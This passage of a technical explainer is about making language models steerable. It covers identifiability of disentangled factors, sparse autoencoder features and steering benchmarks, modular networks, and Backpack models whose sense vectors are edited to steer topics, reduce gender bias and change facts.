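which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

$$u = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

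Because $u^2+v^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, the new pair has the same density as the old one, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal numbers. A second program could draw $u$ and $v$ at random, work out the size and brightness from them, and produce the same pictures equally often. However many pictures we had, we couldn't tell from them which program made them, or whether the concepts are $z_1$ and $z_2$ or $u$ and $v$.

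The two pairs make different controls. A square that is one unit larger than average and has average brightness has $z$ values of (1, 0), and its $u$ and $v$ are both about 0.71. Setting $z_1$ to zero makes the size average and changes nothing else. Setting $u$ to zero while keeping $v$ fixed gives $z$ values of (0.5, 0.5), so the square shrinks and also becomes brighter.

The theorem covers two or more independent factors with any continuous distributions. There are always infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every new one without changing the overall distribution. A plain rotation won't do this for factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a detour through the normal distribution will:

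$$f(z) = \Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns each evenly spread number into a normal one, $R$ rotates the result, and $\Phi$ turns each number back.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. The theorem is about arbitrary ways of generating data, and real data may have structure that a learning method can exploit. To do so, the method needs a correct built-in assumption about that structure.

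They also trained more than 12,000 models to test the six leading methods of the time. Each method trained one network to compress a picture into ten numbers and another to reconstruct the picture from them. An extra penalty encouraged the numbers to represent separate factors, mostly by pushing them towards independence. Size and brightness are independent, but so are $u$ and $v$, so independence can't be used to distinguish the two pairs.

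The pictures were simple and the researchers knew their true factors, so they could score how well each model had separated those factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed that started each training run. Without the true factors, the researchers found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one. Settings that did best on one set of pictures matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another set only 59 per cent of the time.

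Better separation also didn't reliably reduce the data needed for later learning. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores aren't always consistent about what counts as disentangled. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern older methods and simple images, but the theorem doesn't depend on either.

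### Assumptions that single out one answer

The factors are identifiable if the data determine them, apart from trivial changes such as their order. Proofs of identifiability assume more than the independence of the factors.

Linear independent component analysis, a method with a proof from 1994, assumes that the data are weighted sums of independent factors that are not normally distributed. For two evenly spread factors, the possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which $v$ can vary only a little when $u$ is extreme. The rotated factors are therefore no longer independent, and we can use the data to rule them out. Rotating the factors by way of the normal distribution doesn't avoid this, because that transformation isn't a weighted sum.

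For more complicated mixtures, Locatello and colleagues point to results that use order in time. Suppose the square appears in a video, and the correlation between one frame and the next is $\rho_1$ for size and $\rho_2$ for brightness. If size and brightness drift independently, neither predicts the other. But

$$\text{Cov}(u_t, v_{t+1}) = \frac{\rho_1 - \rho_2}{2}$$

so if one factor drifts faster than the other, $u$ in one frame helps to predict $v$ in the next. A method that looks for factors with no such connection can reject the rotated pair.

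Grouped examples can also help. Suppose we know that two pictures show squares of the same size but different brightness. Only one number differs between them under the original description, whereas $u$ and $v$ both differ. The concepts don't need names, but someone still has to know which pictures belong together.

### Why the effect of an activation depends on context

Even if training gave a language model a separate direction for a concept, changing the model's activations along that direction could have different effects in different sentences.

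A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe this running total, known as the residual stream, as a direct path from input to output. If $h$ is the vector before a layer and $F(h)$ is what the layer adds, then adding $\delta$ to $h$ changes the result by

$$\delta + \big[F(h+\delta) - F(h)\big]$$

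The first term is the same in every context, but the second depends on $h$, and therefore on the rest of the sentence, because $F$ is not linear.

For example, suppose a unit in the layer computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where $a$ represents the concept someone wants to adjust and $b$ represents something else in the text. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output by 1 if $b$ is 1, but doesn't change the output if $b$ is 0.

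Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, also makes the effect of changing a vector depend on the surrounding text. Each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, and the weights depend on how their vectors match. Changing one vector can therefore change how much later tokens draw on it, and these effects then pass through the remaining layers. An average over many contexts, such as the one behind the Jacobian lens, describes what a change usually does, but a person using a control needs to know what it will do in a particular sentence.

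### Finding concepts after training

Single activations usually make poor controls because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, using directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover these directions from a trained model.

In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature values $f(x)$ and then reconstructs the vector from them:

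$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. Each remaining value says how strongly to add that feature's direction, which is a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises having many active features. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model whose vectors have 768 numbers. On average only 35 to 44 features were active at once. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and gives it a name.

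This avoids having to list the concepts before training, but it assumes that an activation is a sum of a few concepts out of many. In the example of the squares, suppose most pictures differ from the average in only one factor. The values (1, 0) have one nonzero entry, while the rotated values (0.71, 0.71) have two, so the sparsity penalty favours the original pair. The penalty doesn't help when two concepts always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction can't reliably separate those without additional assumptions.

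To use feature $i$ as a control, Jørgensen and Hansen set its value to a chosen number $\alpha$, reconstruct the vector, and add back the original reconstruction error. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, leaving

$$x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The remaining layers then process this vector as usual, so the effect still depends on context. A sparse autoencoder can provide a cleaner direction to push in, but it doesn't make the rest of the network respond to the push consistently.

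### No single list of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and none of its features breaks down into smaller ones. They tested the last two requirements, and their autoencoders met neither.

To test completeness, they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder had been missing something, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature version. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text containing it. Across the series, reconstruction error kept falling as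 the number of features grew, and no size produced a clearly complete list.

Some of the extra features are finer versions of old ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, split in a larger autoencoder into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Other features combine old ones, because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose each picture has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features can describe every picture with two active at a time, but nine combined features, such as "blue square", need only one. If the autoencoder has room for all nine, the combinations incur a smaller penalty. Someone who wants to change only the colour would then have to turn one combined feature off and another on.

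Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something their parts don't capture. The experiments also covered only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

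The learned features are not unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting values. They matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if both its detector and its direction were similar (a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions). About 42 per cent of features were shared between autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent between those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average run's features appeared in none of the others.

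Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but at least one represented a clear concept. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A designer therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because one autoencoder has no feature for it.

The disagreement depends partly on the autoencoder's design. An older kind, with a different sparsity penalty, gave more consistent features, and earlier studies of small autoencoders of that kind found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. But in Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia, the overlap fell as the number of features grew. We would expect it to rise if larger autoencoders were approaching a single true list.

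### Steering by discovered features

Even if a list of features isn't unique, its features might still work well as controls. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published names of sparse autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

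The simplest way to obtain a direction, difference-in-means, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

The methods also had to detect the concepts in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
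|---|---|---|
| Prompting (a written instruction to include the concept) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows matter most for control. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, so a feature can accurately indicate that a concept is present without being an effective way to introduce it.

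The names may explain part of the weakness. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues say the names often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Prompting also benefits from developers training these models to follow instructions, an advantage that has little to do with internal concepts.

Later work has improved the results of steering with sparse autoencoders, but they still do not outperform prompting. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Features with a predictable effect on the output steered much better than features that only responded to the right inputs, even when the latter looked relevant.

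Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic names with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball", kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag pairs per site, and steered with those. On several sites, the scores came close to LoRA's score in AxBench but stayed below prompting. The features steered almost as well when they dropped their check for an effect on the output. This seems to conflict with the finding by Arad and colleagues, and suggests that better names alone can improve steering considerably.

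Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of retraining LoRA on their tags, so the two methods weren't tested on the same concepts. The tags may be easier than AxBench's concepts, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. A designer usually starts with a concept to control and may not find such a feature.

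When a concept has split, steering it may require several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and that including related split features could help.

Control also requires leaving other abilities intact. In a small test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), researchers strengthened three features of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 or 13.6 per cent, depending on the feature. On a mathematics test, one feature made no difference and the other two lowered accuracy. Three features are too few to generalise from, but Jørgensen and Hansen, who are more optimistic about sparse autoencoders, also describe steering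 with them as a form of controlled damage.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains directions specifically for steering, both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. The method substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on AxBench, and its suppression withstood adversarial prompts that defeated written instructions. But it needs the concept's name and training examples, so it gives up the main advantage of discovered features.

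### Modules that don't specialise

A designer could instead divide the network into modules before training and leave it to training to give each one a job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks with known rules. In the simplest, each example had two numbers and a label $c$ for the rule, and the right answer was

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

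Each network had as many modules as there were rules, between 2 and 32. Its answer was a weighted sum of the modules' answers, $\hat y = \sum_m p_m \hat y_m$, and training determined both the modules and the weights $p_m$. Ideally, each module would learn one rule and contribute only when that rule applied.

Across about 20,000 models, training rarely produced one module for each rule. Some modules contributed almost nothing while others handled several rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules. It persisted even when the researchers let the weights depend only on the rule's label, which removed all irrelevant information. Networks in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule usually performed best, especially with many rules. The self-organised modules did only slightly better than a single undivided network.

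A likely reason for the failure is that training rewarded only the final answer. Every module received the rule's label, so one module could learn two rules and still answer correctly, and the objective didn't favour dividing the rules among modules. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because every training step used fresh examples.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need additional assumptions built into their design or training. They suggest, but did not test, a penalty for using modules unevenly. This penalty would assume that the jobs are of similar size. It might bring idle modules into use, but two modules could still satisfy it by sharing two rules equally.

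The designer has to supply some assumption, and the choice determines what kind of control is possible. Imposing sparsity during training limits how many components are active but doesn't fix what each one does. Labeling some of the concepts, as in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, ties the corresponding components to meanings people know. Hewitt's Backpack instead fixes how a component affects the output.

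## Backpack language models: fixed components with learned meanings

After the words "The CEO believes that", a language model may give "he" a much higher probability than "she". Replacing "CEO" with "nurse" makes "she" more likely than "he", so the bias seems to come from that one word. Removing it requires a change to how the model represents "CEO" that works in every sentence. This is hard in an ordinary transformer, because the effect of altering an activation depends on the rest of the text. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces an architecture that makes such a change possible.

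### From words to predictions

A Backpack has $k$ sense vectors, $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, for every word $x$ in its vocabulary (strictly, every token). These vectors are the same in every text. Most of the 2023 models have 16 sense vectors for each of 50,257 tokens, or 804,112 in all. Each vector has 768 numbers, so storing them all would take about 620 million parameters. Instead, a small network with 46 million parameters computes them from the tokens' ordinary vectors.

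A transformer then reads the text up to position $i$ and produces a weight $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ for each sense $\ell$ of each word $x_j$ read so far. No weight is negative, and for each sense number the weights add up to 1 across the words. The model multiplies every sense vector by its weight and adds up the results:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

After "The CEO believes that", this sum has 64 terms, 16 for each of the four words. Finally, the logit of each possible next word $w$ is the dot product of its vector $e_w$ with the sum:

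$$\text{logit}_i(w) = e_w \cdot o_i$$

A Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights would be the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec. A Backpack's weights instead depend on the whole text and its word order, and the transformer affects the prediction only through these weights.

### Why a sense pushes the same way in every context

Substituting the sum into the formula for the logit gives

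$$\text{logit}_i(w) = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, \big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The number in brackets says how strongly a sense favours the word $w$, and it doesn't depend on the context. If someone multiplies a sense vector by $s$, the logit changes by

$$(s-1)\,\alpha_{\ell i j}\,\big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The weights stay the same because the transformer computes them from the words' ordinary vectors, not the sense vectors. Since $\alpha$ is never negative, turning down a given sense moves a word's logit in the same direction in every context, except where the weight is zero and the logit doesn't change.

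Suppose the logit of "he" is 1.5 above that of "she" in some sentence, and one sense of "CEO" supplies 1.0 of this gap. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Removing the sense reduces the gap to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.6. In a second sentence with the same gap, the transformer might give the sense half as much weight. Removing it would then reduce the gap only to 1.0 and the ratio to about 2.7.

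Removing a sense shifts the prediction in a reliable direction, but the result may still be unwelcome. In a third sentence, the sense might still add 1.0 to the gap in favour of "he", while other words favour "she" and reduce the gap to 0.3. Removing the sense would then make "she" about twice as likely as "he". The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time, because if an edit leads the model to write a different word, that word becomes part of the text and changes the weights for later predictions.

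### What the architecture costs

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes and compared each with an ordinary transformer the same size as the one inside it. All the models were trained on 52 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity measures a model's error in predicting text, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests its grasp of English grammar.

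| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, micro | 30M | 34.4 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack, micro | 40M | 31.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer, mini | 70M | 24.5 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack, mini | 100M | 23.5 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer, small | 124M | 20.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |
| Backpack, small | 170M | 20.1 | 37.5% | 76.3% |

The largest Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match a transformer with 124 million. It also took about 1.4 times as long to process the same text, and Backpacks needed more training steps to converge. Hewitt and colleagues describe the extra parameters as a tradeoff for the control that sense vectors offer.

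As the models got larger, the Backpack's lead in perplexity shrank from 2.9 points to 0.1, and its deficit on the grammar test grew from 2.2 percentage points to 5.6.

The model needed several senses per word to predict text well. In shorter training runs of the mini model, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Going from one sense to four added only about 1.3 million parameters, so the extra size can't explain much of that improvement. Going from 16 to 64 added about 20 million, which may explain part of the drop from 26.0 to 24.1.

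Comparing models of equal size gives a fairer measure of how much the Backpack design worsens prediction. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, trained a Backpack and a transformer with about 70 million parameters each on Wikipedia text. The Backpack's perplexity was 24.60, compared with 21.09 for the transformer. With 350 million parameters and web text, the figures were 20.48 and 18.02.

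At the smaller size, the Backpack uses parameters for sense vectors that the transformer can use for six more layers. This extra depth accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, since a transformer with only as many layers as the Backpack had a perplexity of 23.38. The Backpack still did worse than this shallower transformer, whereas the 2023 Backpacks matched the shallower transformers they were compared with. The later study used different text and far fewer training steps, and a short run would hurt a design that converges slowly.

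### What the senses came to represent

A researcher can inspect a sense by listing the words it favours most. For "science", one sense favours "fiction" and "denial", which often follow the word. Another favours "replication" and "citation", another "religion", another "experiments" and "rats", and another "settled". Hewitt and colleagues say the senses represent different ways a word helps to predict other words; these differ from the separate meanings a dictionary would list.

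Sense vectors with the same number often play a similar role for different words, perhaps because one small network computes all the vectors. Sense 12 generally favours related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". Sense 14 links verbs with their objects, such as "build" with "bridges". Sense 14 also had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings of how similar two verbs are, compared with 0.37 for the word vectors of GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters.

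Nobody specified these roles, and at least some have meanings that people recognise, as Hewitt's recommendation requires. But the lists show only the top of a ranking, and every sense scores the whole vocabulary. Some senses also mix different meanings. In a Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two senses most specific to "rock" both combined geology with music.

### Topics, pronouns and laptops

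In the first control experiment, Hewitt and colleagues steered the model towards a topic described by a few words, such as "arts, culture". They ranked all the sense vectors by how strongly they favoured those words. At the strongest setting, they multiplied the top 20 per cent by 3.3 and the next 20 per cent by 3, then reduced the multipliers as the topic appeared in the text. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics and used a classifier to check whether each text was on topic.

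The baseline was PPLM, a slower method that uses gradients to steer an ordinary transformer. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Texts on topic | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium control | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest control | 35.3% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8% | 0.95 |
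| PPLM, weaker setting | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, stronger setting | 37.7% | 0.41 |

The Backpack kept more of its quality for a similar amount of control. But even the strongest setting put only about a third of the texts on topic, and it did so by changing 40 per cent of the sense vectors rather than a single control for each topic.

The second experiment concerned pronouns. While inspecting the senses of job titles, the researchers noticed that sense 10 often expressed a gender stereotype. For "nurse" it raised the score of "She" and lowered those of "himself" and "his", and for "developer" it lowered the scores of "She" and "herself". They measured the bias for a set of occupations, using sentences such as "My CEO said that". For each sentence they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1.

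| Model and change | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Backpack, unchanged | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each occupation | 2.16 |
| Transformer, unchanged | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the occupation's vector | 6.72 |
| Transformer, best fraction of that direction removed | 7.02 |

Removing sense 10 eliminated 44 per cent of the excess over 1. Adjusting how much of it to remove for each occupation, using a separate set of sentences, raised this to 65 per cent. The transformer baseline is weak, however, because it changes only the vector that enters the network, and later layers can restore the bias. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test light retraining here. The Backpack was also less biased to begin with, for reasons they couldn't explain.

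In the third experiment, the researchers edited a fact by replacing the association between "MacBook" and "Apple" with one between "MacBook" and "HP". In outline, they changed each sense vector of "MacBook" to

$$\tilde C_\ell = C_\ell + a_\ell\,\big(\hat e_{\text{HP}} - e_{\text{Apple}}\big)$$

where $a_\ell$ measures how strongly the sense favours "Apple" and $\hat e_{\text{HP}}$ is the vector for "HP", rescaled to allow for the different lengths of the two vectors. Senses unrelated to Apple hardly change. Given the start of a sentence about the MacBook, the edited model went on to write about HP's computers and otherwise produced the usual sort of text.

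This demonstration included a few samples but no success rate. The equations also show that the edit affects what "MacBook" contributes once it has appeared in the text, but doesn't change the senses of "Apple", so those can still favour "MacBook" in a sentence that mentions Apple first.

### Editing a model from one example

In these experiments, researchers chose the senses and worked out the changes by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated both steps in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* and compared the result with ordinary retraining.

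In their test, a model learned each desired behaviour from one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". It then had to apply this in more natural text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital. The model succeeded if it gave the right capital a probability of at least 20 per cent. Other tasks covered company chief executives, recent events, social stereotypes, pronouns, and the agreement of rare verbs with their subjects. The edited model's average loss on general text could rise by no more than a set limit (0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent), so a method couldn't succeed by making the model worse in general.

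Hewitt and colleagues first tried ordinary transformers from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They retrained either all the parameters or, using LoRA, a small set of adjustments to some layers. Both methods minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[L] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{general text}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The first term is the error on the examples. The second discourages changes outside the examples by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the old ones.

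With this penalty, LoRA did better on average than MEMIT, a leading method designed for editing facts. But MEMIT normally also receives information about which words in the example sentence name the thing to edit. When the researchers supplied this information for the largest Pythia model, MEMIT's improvement rose from 2.7 to 21.0 percentage points on capitals and from 7.3 to 32.2 on pronouns. The result favours light retraining when only an example sentence is available, but it doesn't show that specialised editing is generally worse.

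The researchers introduced sense fine-tuning for the Backpack. For each example, it selects about ten sense vectors that receive much more weight in the example than in general text. Training then adjusts only these vectors, not the transformer that computes the weights. For a factual example, each step moves them towards the vector of the desired word and away from the average vector of the words the model currently predicts.

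They also transferred the edits to GPT-J, which has about 35 times as many parameters and no sense vectors. They measured how editing changed the small Backpack's log-probabilities and added that change, scaled by a factor $\beta$, to GPT-J's own:

$$\log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{Backpack}}^{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{Backpack}}^{\text{original}}\big)$$

The table gives the average improvement in success rate, in percentage points, after rescaling these scores into probabilities in the case of GPT-J.

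| Model and method | Loss may rise 0.1% | Loss may rise 0.01% | Loss may rise 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, all parameters | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backpack, LoRA | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Backpack, sense fine-tuning | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, all parameters | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J, with the Backpack's edits | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

This is the best evidence that the built-in components are worth having, because it compares them with retraining the same model. Under the strictest limit, retraining achieved almost nothing, while sense fine-tuning still worked. But more than three-quarters of the total gain across the six tasks came from pronouns, which improved by 12.0 points, and verb agreement, which improved by 10.6. Capitals improved by 2.6 points and recent events by 0.2.

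When the limit was looser, retraining GPT-J directly worked better than borrowing the Backpack's edits. Sense fine-tuning also sometimes generalised too far. Except under the strictest limit, it somewhat worsened predictions on texts to which the lesson should not apply, such as a description of Kyoto after a lesson about Japan's capital.

### What the form does not guarantee

The gender sense supports Hewitt's recommendation, since nobody had to list gender as a concept before training. But the architecture didn't guarantee that such a sense would exist. The researchers found it by inspecting the trained model, and only for certain nouns. Sense 10 of "science", for example, favours "settled" instead.

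When a pair of words can express the concept, designers can find the relevant senses partly by calculation instead of by inspection. For each job title, Skianis and colleagues chose the sense for which $C(x)_\ell \cdot (e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}})$ was furthest from zero. Removing that sense reduced the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" by 31 per cent in an original-style Backpack with 170 million parameters, and by 25 per cent in one with 350 million. The most gendered sense of a word therefore accounted for less than half of the bias, and the rest came from the word's other senses or from other words in the sentence.

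Many behaviours have no obvious place in the sense vectors. Sarcasm, for instance, depends on how words relate to each other and to the situation. A Backpack can represent such relations only in the weights, which an ordinary transformer computes. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about negation, arguing that the network can detect it and redistribute the weights if the right senses are available in the text. If so, the model can handle negation, but turning a sense up or down won't change how it does so.

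A Backpack also can't use one word's sense to argue against a prediction in one context and for it in another. A context can ignore the river sense of "bank", but it can't give that sense a negative weight. Skianis and colleagues removed this restriction by subtracting one set of weights from another:

$$\alpha_\ell = \alpha_\ell^{(1)} - \lambda_\ell\, \alpha_\ell^{(2)}$$

In their version, a financial context changed the weight of the river sense from −0.10 to −0.50. Perplexity fell from 24.60 to 23.52 at 70 million parameters and from 20.48 to 19.96 at 350 million. At the smaller size, adding the two sets instead of subtracting one from the other produced only 28 per cent of the gain, so most of it depended on the negative weights.

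The new model loses Hewitt's guarantee that a sense always changes a word's logit in the same direction. Every sense has a positive weight in some contexts and a negative one in others, so strengthening a sense can raise a word's logit in one sentence and lower it in another. We can still calculate exactly what a sense contributes to any given prediction, but we need to see the context to know the direction.

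For the pronoun test, Skianis and colleagues worked around this by forcing the chosen sense's weights to be negative everywhere. At 170 million parameters, this cut the gap by 39.7 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent when they did the same to the original design. It also disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words less than a third as much as it did in the original design. At 70 million parameters, the original design was more efficient. Each result comes from a single training run.

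None of these studies compares a Backpack with an equally large language model built around a list of named concepts. They show that fixing the form has drawbacks, but they can't show that it has smaller drawbacks than fixing the concepts, which Hewitt's recommendation depends on.

### When a token is not a word

The architecture attaches meaning to tokens, which works best when a token is a whole word. For the example "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", sense fine-tuning adjusted vectors belonging to "aur", a fragment of "Nauru". Other words whose tokens include "aur" use the same vectors, so the edit can affect them too, although the transformer may give the vectors little weight in those words.

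Chinese is a harder test because many words consist of several characters, and a character's meaning may be only loosely related to that of the word. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, trained Backpacks with one token per character. Their smaller Backpack had a slightly lower perplexity than its transformer (16.25 against 16.66), but their larger one, with 134 million parameters, had a higher perplexity than a transformer with 104 million (9.18 against 8.87). The comparison therefore again became less favourable to the Backpack with size. Training was also less stable, because the Backpack's weighted sum does not limit the size of its result, so a poor batch of text could cause very large changes in the sense vectors.

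The characters nevertheless combined in an orderly way. The senses of the characters for "electricity" and "brain", for example, together supply the meaning of "computer". Sun and Hewitt expected a word's characters to receive similar relative weights wherever the word appeared, and in over 90 per cent of cases the proportions varied by no more than 20 per cent. Simple averages of the characters' sense vectors also matched people's judgements of word similarity better than the transformer's input vectors did.

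Sun and Hewitt traced a source of gender bias to particular senses of Chinese characters and reduced the bias by changing those senses. These edits are less specific than edits to an English Backpack, because one character can appear in many words.

### Attempts at larger scale

In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues didn't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive with transformers as models grew, or whether they could represent everything a transformer can. Cruz, Adelani and Aji built the largest later Backpacks for *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), using transformers with 345 million and 762 million parameters. They trained the models on English, then adapted them to other languages using sentences paired with their translations.

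Larger models did better. In Indonesian, perplexity fell from 10.58 with the smallest transformer to 8.18 with the largest, and accuracy on tests of reasoning and comprehension rose slightly. But Cruz and colleagues didn't train an ordinary transformer of each size in the same way for comparison, so the results don't show whether the Backpack's disadvantage grows or shrinks with size. They leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

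In one test relevant to control, they kept only the most heavily weighted sense of each token. The average prediction error in Indonesian, measured as cross-entropy, rose from 2.88 to 8.58. Removing all the other senses was bound to do some damage, but the result shows that the adapted models relied on mixtures of senses. A person reading one sense at a time would miss much of what determines a prediction.

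Converting an existing transformer would avoid training a large Backpack from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* with SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. Conversion raised its perplexity from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. The result was poor even when they kept the original network fixed and trained only the new sense components.

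Cruz and Aji suggest that a small set of sense vectors can't reproduce the variety of vectors the original model used. With 32 dimensions, matching the usual number of senses per word in their experiments, they could capture only 85 per cent of the variation in its final layer. They accept that this doesn't prove it's impossible. A Backpack adds up the senses of every word in the text, so a passage of 100 words would provide 3,200 vectors.

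Their alternative leaves the transformer intact and adds the weighted sum of senses, $M$, to its final vector, $B$:

$$H = B + gM$$

Training starts with $g$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Its perplexity after training was 25.09, almost the same as the original's. To test whether the senses could be used to control the model, Cruz and Aji made one sense of a word 20 per cent stronger and checked whether this raised the probability of words that people had judged to be good substitutes. It did in 90 per cent of 5,161 cases when they used the model's own predictions to help choose the sense, and in about half when they chose it at random.

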